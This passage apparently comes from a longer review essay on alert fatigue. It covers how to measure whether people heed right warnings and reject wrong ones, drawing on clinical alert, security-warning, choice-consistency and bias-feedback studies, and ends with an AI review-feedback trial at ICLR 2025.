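Suppose two systems each issue 100 warnings, of which 30 are right and 70 are wrong. Users of system A override 80 warnings, of which 65 are wrong and 15 are right. Users of system B override only 40, of which 20 are wrong and 20 are right.

A's users made better changes than B's, though a manager who saw only the override rates would prefer B. B's users accepted 60 warnings, 50 of them wrong, so they made 10 real corrections and changed 50 decisions they should have left alone. A's users made 15 real corrections and 5 bad changes.

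Two other rates make the difference visible:

right warnings heeded = right warnings that people acted on ÷ all right warnings

wrong warnings rejected = wrong warnings that people overrode ÷ all wrong warnings

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 80% | 40% |
| **Right warnings heeded** | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| **Wrong warnings rejected** | 65 of 70 (93%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

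Judging the users requires knowing both how often they reject wrong warnings and how often they heed right ones. Someone who dismisses every warning unread rejects all the wrong ones but heeds none of the right ones, and someone who accepts every warning does the reverse.

Most appropriateness reviews can't provide either rate, because the reviewers look only at overrides. Slight and colleagues' 68% excludes the 40% of alerts that clinicians accepted, some of which may have led them to drop a good prescription. To calculate both rates, reviewers also need a sample of accepted alerts.

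Park and colleagues did look at both. Only 28 of the 382 alerts they studied were right, and doctors heeded 13 of those (46%). They rejected 340 of the 354 wrong ones (96%). As with the users of system A, nearly all these doctors' overrides were right, but they also overrode more than half of the correct alerts.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports the opposite pattern among pharmacists who checked prescriptions with the help of a language model. The model issued 77 warnings, and the pharmacists overrode only 11 (14%). They followed 61 of the 62 warnings that an expert panel judged right (98%) and overrode 10 of the 15 it judged wrong (67%). The low override rate was a good sign here because most of the warnings were right. The pharmacists were also there to review prescriptions, whereas a doctor who gets an alert is usually trying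 to do something else.

The panel later re-examined some prescriptions it had originally passed and decided that three were inappropriate. If the warnings about those three were among the five "wrong" warnings that the pharmacists had accepted, reclassifying them raises the share of wrong warnings rejected from 67% to 83%, without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour.

### Measuring alert fatigue

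A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though people often treat it as proof. It doesn't show whether appropriate responses have become less common, or whether the number or quality of the alerts is to blame.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning an explicit test of whether it is present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. But the number of alerts is a suspected cause of fatigue, so counting them doesn't show whether fatigue is present. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

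Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. They argue that tired clinicians who were dismissing everything would have overridden every type of alert about equally often. These clinicians may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. If so, the hospital should make the danger clearer, because sending fewer interaction alerts might only hide some of the serious ones.

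Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as a busy season. The baseline is needed because fatigue presumably takes time to build up, so a clinician who ignored an alert from its first day probably has some other reason. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the proposal.

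A single rate of appropriate responses across all alerts can hide alert fatigue. In Park and colleagues' sample, doctors responded appropriately to 353 of 382 alerts, or 92.4%. If they had dismissed every alert without reading it, they would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7%, because 354 of the alerts were wrong.

Tracking the two rates separately avoids this. People with alert fatigue should heed a smaller share of right warnings, while the share of wrong warnings they reject should hold steady or rise. But right warnings can be scarce. Park and colleagues' 46% is based on only 28 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, and even a large fall could go unnoticed. A single grants officer might have to receive right warnings for years before anyone could tell whether she had stopped heeding them.

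### When reviewers disagree about which warnings were right

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing which warnings were right, and that is hard in practice, even in medicine. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed 24 often-overridden interaction alerts to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists at a hospital, and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off. No more than 13 of the 24 people agreed on turning off any one alert. They all wanted to keep patients from harm, but they differed in what they knew about the drugs and in how closely their departments monitored patients.

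Reviewers of grant decisions may share even less. They should therefore answer two questions about the officer's warnings separately. The first is whether the message was accurate. Reviewers can settle that from the files, which show that she wrote that need counts most and funded the bus driver ahead of the cleaner. The second is whether the conflict gave her good reason to change the award. The fund should record how the reviewers split on this second question. If they talk until they reach a consensus, as Park and colleagues' reviewers did, the final figures will hide the disagreement.

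In a hypothetical example, five reviewers with different views about hardship grants read 100 accurate warnings that a grants officer received. They all agree that 20 warnings gave her good reason to change the award and that 40 did not, but they disagree about the other 40. The officer heeded 15 of the 20 warnings that gave good reason (75%) and rejected 36 of the 40 that did not (90%). She heeded 10 of the disputed warnings and rejected 30.

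The fund could report the rates for the agreed cases alone, but those are probably the easy ones. If it includes the contested cases, the share of right warnings she heeded could be anywhere from 30%, if she was wrong in every contested case, to 83%, if she was right in every one. The share of wrong warnings she rejected could be anywhere from 72% to 94%. The fund would know that she is fairly good at rejecting wrong warnings, but it would know very little about whether she heeds right ones.

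Reviewers should also judge each warning before they learn how she responded, since knowing that she kept the award may lead them to look for reasons to defend or condemn her decision. The fund would then need to repeat the exercise with similar cases and the same mix of reviewers. Otherwise, sound responses might appear to fall only because the second panel was stricter.

The officer could be one of the reviewers. Some months later, the fund could give her the same files with the names, her decisions and the warnings removed, and ask her which applicant should have won. If she agrees with the warnings she dismissed, she probably dismissed them too quickly. She might remember some of the cases, though. And if she has always undervalued people with gaps in their employment, she may do it again.

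## Why people stop responding to frequent warnings

The term "alert fatigue" describes a decline in how often people respond to warnings, but doesn't explain it. People may have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, or they may get too many at once to pick out the useful ones. They may have stopped noticing a message they have seen too often, or they may just be tired. The cause matters because changing a pop-up's colour might help someone who has stopped noticing it, but not someone with good reason to distrust it.

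### False alarms

When inconsistent decisions are rare, even an accurate detector issues mostly wrong warnings. Suppose the grants officer makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are inconsistent. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of the inconsistent decisions, which is 45. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 10% of the 950 consistent decisions, which is 95. The officer gets 140 warnings, of which 45 are right.

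The general formula uses the base rate, which is the share of all decisions that are inconsistent:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are inconsistent, the same detector does much worse:

| | 50 inconsistent decisions | 10 inconsistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Right warnings** | 45 | 9 |
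| **Wrong warnings** | 95 | 99 |
| **All warnings** | 140 | 108 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 32% | 8% |

If warnings make the officer more consistent, a smaller share of later warnings will be correct. If her inconsistent decisions fall from 50 to 10, she still gets 108 warnings, but only one in twelve is right. To keep the share of correct warnings at 32%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 19 of her 990 consistent decisions, which would take a specificity of about 98%.

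In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of them or none.

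Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If the officer changed a random 32% of the awards the detector flagged, she would be right about 56% of the time (0.32 × 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.68), compared with 68% if she ignored every warning. Ignoring them all would be sensible if both kinds of mistake were equally bad and she had no way to check the warnings.

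Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when they can check them and when they can't. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The detector was equally good throughout, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check, they eventually acted on about 16% of alarms if 10% were true, and on nearly all of them if 70% or more were true. Of the 35 people who worked with alarms that were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

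In the next experiment, 80 other people could open a display that showed whether the container was really faulty. This took about eight seconds and interrupted their other task, ordering chemicals. Hardly anyone ignored the alarms any more. Even when only 10% were true, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking left less time for ordering, and people with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 when nobody could check. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding another simultaneous task did affect the results.

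So people may put up with many false alarms if they can check them and have time to. This is encouraging for a message that shows the officer her own sentence about need and a list of earlier cases. But reading those cases takes much longer than eight seconds and, unlike checking the plant's display, doesn't settle which decision is right. The participants also earned points for each correct decision and worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would keep checking for a year.

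A warning's reliability doesn't always have much effect on whether people respond to it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether or not the sounds were reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with systems that had different false alarm rates. Drivers can watch the road themselves, which may be why the sounds made little difference.

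A long run of false alarms may affect how hospital doctors treat the alerts that are worth reading. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. They had good reason to expect false alarms, because in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

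But doctors also overrode 98.8% of the alerts about drugs that the patient had no record of taking, and 98.5% of those that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction. Many of these overrides may have been right too, since only about 10% of all alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Still, if doctors had judged each alert on its content, the rates would probably differ by more than a fraction of a point. Doctors told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate the alerts and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

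### Too many warnings at once

Most hospital data don't let researchers separate the effect of alerts' quality from the effect of their number. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) made the most careful attempt to do so in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They distinguish two explanations that people often confuse. One is cognitive overload, in which a person gets more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. The other is desensitisation, in which a person responds less and less to a particular alert because they keep seeing it.

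If overload is the problem, doctors' response to an alert should depend on how many others arrive with it and how many of those are useless, and the hospital should remove the useless ones. If desensitisation is the problem, doctors should respond best to a new alert soon after its launch and less well each month after that. The hospital might then do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

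Ancker and colleagues studied records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

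Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, after adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats of ones they had already received for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

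The drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, but a weaker one, because a rate below 1% has little room to fall. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference between the patients, such as how many drugs they were taking, may explain this. That is plausible, but an unmeasured difference could also explain the results that do fit.

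Part of the 30% drop may have a less worrying explanation. Clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If they acted on the same number however many they received, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would by itself lower the acceptance rate by 24%. The extra reminders would have achieved nothing, but they wouldn't have made anyone miss the useful ones.

In *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesigned alert appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but clinicians still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient. Clicks per appearance fell from about 60% to 14% because the alert appeared more often, which could look like a collapse in attention.

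Repeated reminders can lower the acceptance rate in the same way, because a clinician who rejects a reminder for a good reason will probably reject it again. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. One considered refusal can therefore lead to many overrides, and these figures don't distinguish those from thoughtless ones.

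Experiments give some support to the idea that people pay less attention to each warning when they get more of them. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which the odds of recalling what a message said fell by 41% for each additional message per week. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with a patient monitor's default alarm settings and 15 with settings adapted to the patient. The second group got fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. But adapting the settings presumably removed mostly irrelevant alarms, so this group may have responded more often because its alarms were more reliable.

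In that study, people who felt a higher workload also answered fewer alarms. In New York, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more work over a year didn't accept fewer alerts. Both findings can be true, because the New York study measured workload by counting patients and visits over the whole year and had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A doctor with few patients that year could still have been rushed when an alert appeared.

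### Seeing the same warning again

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders from the month each one first appeared. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a fall. Later in the season, more of these patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two other reminders rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three had no clear pattern.

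This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because it comes from just six reminders. The clinicians had also been getting thousands of alerts a year from the same system, so a new reminder may have looked to them like an old one. If so, its acceptance rate might have been low from the first day instead of starting high and falling.

A longer study of a single alert did find a decline. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's report, *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, the physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% at the end, and the rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off. Ancker and colleagues describe the 2.7%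 as a weekly fall, but that would have left a rate of about 19% after 36 weeks, not 35%.

The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Perhaps the physicians kept clicking on the alerts but thought less about each patient. They may also have referred most of the suitable patients in the first months, which would have made the later alerts less useful. Recruiting for a trial is also partly a favour to the researchers, and physicians may tire of that sooner than of protecting their patients.

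The best evidence that people tune out familiar warnings comes from computer security. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

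Many of the same researchers then ran a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and saw each of 40 warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for instance by turning red or jiggling. Brain responses and eye movements showed that attention fell during each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it also declined from day to day. Changing the warnings slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

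People need less time to take in something they recognise, so a weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone is ignoring a warning. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three apps on their own phones each weekday. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data.

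The students initially rejected 87% of the apps with one of these permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can apparently get used to warnings without being overwhelmed by them.

The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that a warning's unchanging look was part of the problem. Students were assigned to the groups at random, and the apps were harmless in both. The students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, which could explain why both groups got worse, but not why one got so much worse than the other.

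The warnings that kept the same design still had different text, because each app asked for different permissions. Students got used to them even though they needed to read that text. The same could happen to the grants officer, whose warnings would each name a different applicant but otherwise look alike. This finding also makes it more likely that the new reminders in New York were less effective because they looked like all the others.

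A changing design may help less, though, when warnings are often wrong. The students were always supposed to reject an app when its warning listed a forbidden permission, so more attention led directly to better decisions. If two thirds of the officer's warnings are wrong, a design that makes her look at all of them will also make her spend more time on the wrong ones, and she may learn sooner that the warnings are usually wrong.

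### Late in the shift

People may also stop using a good system because they are tired. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, an AI system that advised doctors in a busy emergency department. Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, so bad advice is unlikely to explain the drop.

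Doctors also opened the software less often as a shift went on. The odds of opening it fell by 28% with each additional hour worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that rate is constant, a doctor who opens it for half of the patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil blames exhaustion, which may be right, but other things could also have changed over a shift. The department may have been busier later on, or doctors may have been finishing cases they had already thought through. Their odds of using the system were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, so they seem to have been choosing the cases where they thought it would help. Exhaustion within a shift also can't easily explain the fall over four weeks, since doctors sleep between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have learned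 which cases they could handle without the system.

The study measured doctors' use of the system, not their response to warnings, so it is most relevant to the grants officer if she has to consult her system herself. Even then, use does not always fall. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that use of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics rose over three months.

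### Warnings about the same habit

The number of warnings should be less of a problem for the officer than for a doctor. If her 1,000 decisions take a year, 140 warnings come to fewer than three a week, and her attention could recover in the days between them. Unlike an emergency doctor, she can usually leave a difficult award until the morning, so the fund could avoid warning her at the end of the day.

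False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem. She learns from experience how often the warnings seem right to her, and people don't always recognise a fair criticism. If she accepts only 15 of the 45 right warnings as fair, the system will seem right 11% of the time instead of 32%. Since she seldom learns how her decisions turned out, she could come to distrust a system that is considerably better than she thinks.

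Repetition is probably the biggest problem, because one habit can produce most of the warnings a person gets. Suppose 30 of the 45 correct warnings concern people with gaps in their employment. The officer will read the same criticism 30 times in a year, each time in the same box and with the same sentence from her note. If she rejected it in January, she will probably reject it in March without reading to the end. Clinicians similarly overrode most repeats of a reminder they had already turned down.

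Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeats for the same patient, and Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient seems to tolerate the drug. This makes sense when the repeat contains nothing new, but the officer's thirtieth warning is about a different applicant, who may lose a grant because of the same habit. By then, there is also stronger evidence that she has the habit. A rule that suppressed repeated criticism would reduce the demands on her attention, but it would also hide the habits that affect the most applicants.

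But she may have been right in January. She may have explained that she gives priority to people whose debt one payment would clear, and that people with gaps in their employment usually owe more. If the system keeps comparing her awards with the old sentence about need, it will wrongly warn her every time she follows a rule she has thought about and explained. It should compare her later awards with that explanation instead. It would then warn her again only if she turned down someone with a gap in their employment whose debt one payment would have cleared, which her explanation doesn't account for.

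## How people respond when shown that their own judgments conflict

If a warning shows a person that her decision conflicts with a principle she accepts, she can change the decision, give up the principle, or keep both and live with the conflict. Economists and psychologists have been testing which option people take since the 1960s, mostly by having them choose between gambles. Choosing a gamble is very different from awarding a hardship grant, but gambles let researchers state a principle exactly and prove that two choices together break it.

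### Savage's error

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage a pair of problems much like these. Each option is a lottery with 100 tickets and one winning draw:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1, option A** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Problem 1, option B** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
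| **Problem 2, option C** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| **Problem 2, option D** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people pick A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also pick D over C because the chance of winning is nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. These choices together break Savage's own "sure-thing principle", under which people should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option they choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets the two problems are identical, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

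Savage broke the principle too. He thought it over, changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the first answer was not an error, because giving up a certain fortune is different from trading one slim chance for another.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do as Savage did. They had 29 people choose between gambles of this kind, read an argument against the position they had taken, and choose again. Few changed their choices, and breaking the principle remained the most common response. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that later experiments with real payments confirmed the finding.

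### Rules that people chose for themselves

Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said they accepted Savage's principle. They learned about it when an experimenter told them they had broken it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles.

Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The researchers explained six rules using coloured circles that stood for gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied automatically to a later choice or to make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% of participants accepted a typical rule. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked choices in which people often break the rules.

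Under one rule, if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is withdrawn. A participant might break it by choosing a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, then switching to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 option is withdrawn. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

Finally, each participant saw their conflicts one at a time, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and the wording favoured none of these. This is what they did in 468 conflicts:

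| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your pick when an option you rejected is withdrawn | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two gambles share a part, keep your pick when another shared part replaces it | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
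| Keep your pick when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All six** | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule.

Some participants may have changed their choices only because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer C to A". Only about 10% of participants accepted a typical opposite rule, so participants could generally tell a good rule from a bad one. When people who had accepted a bad rule later broke it, they dropped the rule in 35% of conflicts and changed their choices to fit it in 20%.

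An online version with 500 people tested only the rule about mixing both gambles with a third, and its results were less reassuring. People changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, whether the conflict was with this rule or its opposite. They were also less attentive than the students, and those who understood the rules poorly were more likely to accept the opposite rule.

Changing a choice also doesn't show that someone has thought hard about it. In the online version, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the sensible rule (36% against 17%). People who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If the grants officer's manager counted every changed award as a success, he would include some that she changed simply because she received a warning.

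Participants may also have grown tired of resolving conflicts. They left 31% of their first conflicts alone and 40% of their last ones, a difference that chance could explain. But in a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%. People accepted more rules in that version and so had more conflicts to go through.

### Why the experiments disagree

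Slovic and Tversky found that people mostly kept their choices, while Nielsen and Rehbeck found that they often changed them. Part of the difference arises because Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall result combines several rules. Their rule about mixing gambles is the closest to Savage's principle, which Slovic and Tversky tested. People kept their original choices in 63% of conflicts with that rule, either by dropping the rule or by leaving the conflict unresolved, which broadly agrees with Slovic and Tversky's finding.

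In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time to test whether people changed their choices more often to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this for only two rules, the one about withdrawn options and the one about preferring A to C. They also tested the rule about withdrawn options in a new online experiment with 451 people and found the same effect, though smaller.

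Bayle and colleagues suggest that people have trouble seeing how their choices break the more complicated rules. This explanation fits the low revision rates for rules about mixed gambles, but it's a poor one for the rule about making the same choice each time, which is simple and had the highest revision rate in the table. However, the students' choices conflicted with the opposite rule only seven times, too few for a useful comparison.

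Who brings up the principle also matters. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that their participants had in effect given themselves the advice, so they had less reason to change a choice out of embarrassment in front of an expert. A warning that quotes the officer's own note has the same advantage over one that quotes a principle the software's designers chose, even if she would have agreed with that principle.

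People are also more likely to keep a choice if they can see a good reason for it. Herweg and colleagues repeated Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, both gambles had the same chance of paying €30, but the better one had a slightly higher chance of paying €9 instead of nothing. A single draw decided both gambles, however, and in 20% of draws the better one paid nothing while the worse one paid €30. Someone who expected to strongly regret missing the €30 might sensibly choose the worse gamble.

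Herweg and colleagues also left out the nonsense rules, which may have made the sensible ones look more attractive, and let people review all their choices under a rule together. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up changing the choices and accepting the rule, and as intentional if they kept the choices and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

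Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in 47% of conflicts. That figure and Herweg and colleagues' 70% may not hold for other decisions, because both teams picked gambles that would produce violations. The grants officer wrote the principle herself, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had in effect done, but her awards usually have some merit, as did many of the choices in Herweg and colleagues' experiment. She will probably keep more of her awards than Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure for simple rules would suggest, and she will be right to keep some of them.

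In both experiments, people could drop the rule as easily as they could change a choice. If a message offers the officer only "look at this case again", dropping the rule is harder than changing her decision. She should be able to edit her note from the same screen, much as Zhang and Davis's ranking tool lets people change the weights instead of the order.

An AI that warns someone about unequal treatment may have no written principle to show them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) explicitly pointed out conflicts between people's answers to hypothetical questions about investing for retirement. They didn't name the principle behind each conflict, but they let people reconsider their answers. According to Herweg and colleagues, people on average moved towards consistency. So a conflict may matter to people even if they haven't already accepted the principle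 behind it, though these choices affected only their own imaginary savings.

### Learning about one's own bias

Learning that you treat some people worse than others is harder to accept than learning that you made inconsistent choices between gambles, because it feels more like an accusation. Two studies show what professionals did after they learned this about themselves.

Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, studied teachers in Italian schools, who gave immigrant students lower grades than native students of similar ability. The teachers took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs, for example, immigrant names with good or bad words. Some teachers, chosen at random, learned their scores before they assigned grades, and the others learned them afterwards. The grade gap between native and immigrant students was smaller among the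 teachers who learned their scores first.

Because the teachers who learned their scores early were chosen at random, this is good evidence that learning the scores changed the grades. A second experiment compared showing teachers their scores with sending them a general message about avoiding bias. On average the two worked about equally well, but the teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded only when shown their own scores. That supports telling people something specific about themselves instead of sending everyone the same reminder.

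But the teachers saw only a test score, which didn't show whether their grades were unfair. The test is a noisy measure of a person's associations, and a teacher can have a strong association without letting it affect her marking. An earlier version of the paper warned that disclosure might also change the behaviour of unbiased teachers. If a fair teacher raises immigrants' grades because her score alarmed her, she is acting on an unsound warning, but the smaller average gap will still look like an improvement.

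The second study, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018), compared professional basketball games in the United States before and after May 2007. That month, newspapers and broadcasters widely covered research suggesting that referees called more fouls on players of a different race from their own. The bias had continued in the seasons between the end of that research's data and the media coverage, but it disappeared afterwards.

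The referees were experts making fast decisions in their normal work, which makes the result more impressive than one from a laboratory. Pope and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that referees became aware of the bias and changed how they made decisions. But the coverage reached every referee at once, so there was no comparison group. The referees also knew that the public and their employer had heard about the bias, and they may have responded to being watched. The officer would read her warning in private, so she might not react as strongly.

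A more recent experiment showed people an AI's possible bias instead of their own. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special training to grant or deny parole. The candidates' details came from real criminal records, but the researchers used each record for Black and white men and women alike, so that no group had worse histories than another. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

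Daish and colleagues simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were wrong as often as right and favoured no group, and the level of AI bias shown in the chart was random. They report that people were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone, but describe the gain over balanced recommendations without a chart as marginal. The chart also lowered the software's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

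The fairness result has a serious problem. The researchers measured bias as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for one group and for another. This difference tends to be larger when there are fewer cases, even for someone with no bias, and participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart. An unbiased person who decides four cases about Black candidates and four about white candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which counts as a gap of 25 percentage points.

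Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The last row below shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for unbiased people with a 60% chance of being right on every case:

| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 cases) | With recommendation (16) | With recommendation and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Between Black and white candidates** | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
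| **Between men and women** | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| **Expected from chance alone** | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

The whole decline in these gaps could therefore come from the number of cases. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but that finding is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The experiment gives little reason to think that a chart of the AI's bias makes people fairer. Participants saw no evidence of their own bias, so the experiment couldn't have shown how people respond to it.

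### Comments from an AI on finished work

The largest test of AI comments on people's own judgments took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference where volunteer reviewers score submitted papers and write comments for the authors. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read each review alongside the paper and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the trial.

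The system checked each review for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a language model drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were wrong or too picky, and a fifth formatted the result. The suggestions then had to pass four automated checks, including whether they were constructive and whether they did more than repeat the review. The reviewer received them about an hour after submitting the review and could ignore them.

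The experiment randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for the system to comment on. Of these, 2,692 needed no suggestions and 829 got none because the suggestions failed the checks twice. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Some of the gap might arise because the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no feedback. But even if nobody revised the selected reviews that got no feedback, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the suggestions clearly prompted many revisions.

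Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 17.5%. Those who made any revisions adopted about two thirds of the suggestions they got, and people with fewer suggestions tended to adopt a larger share.

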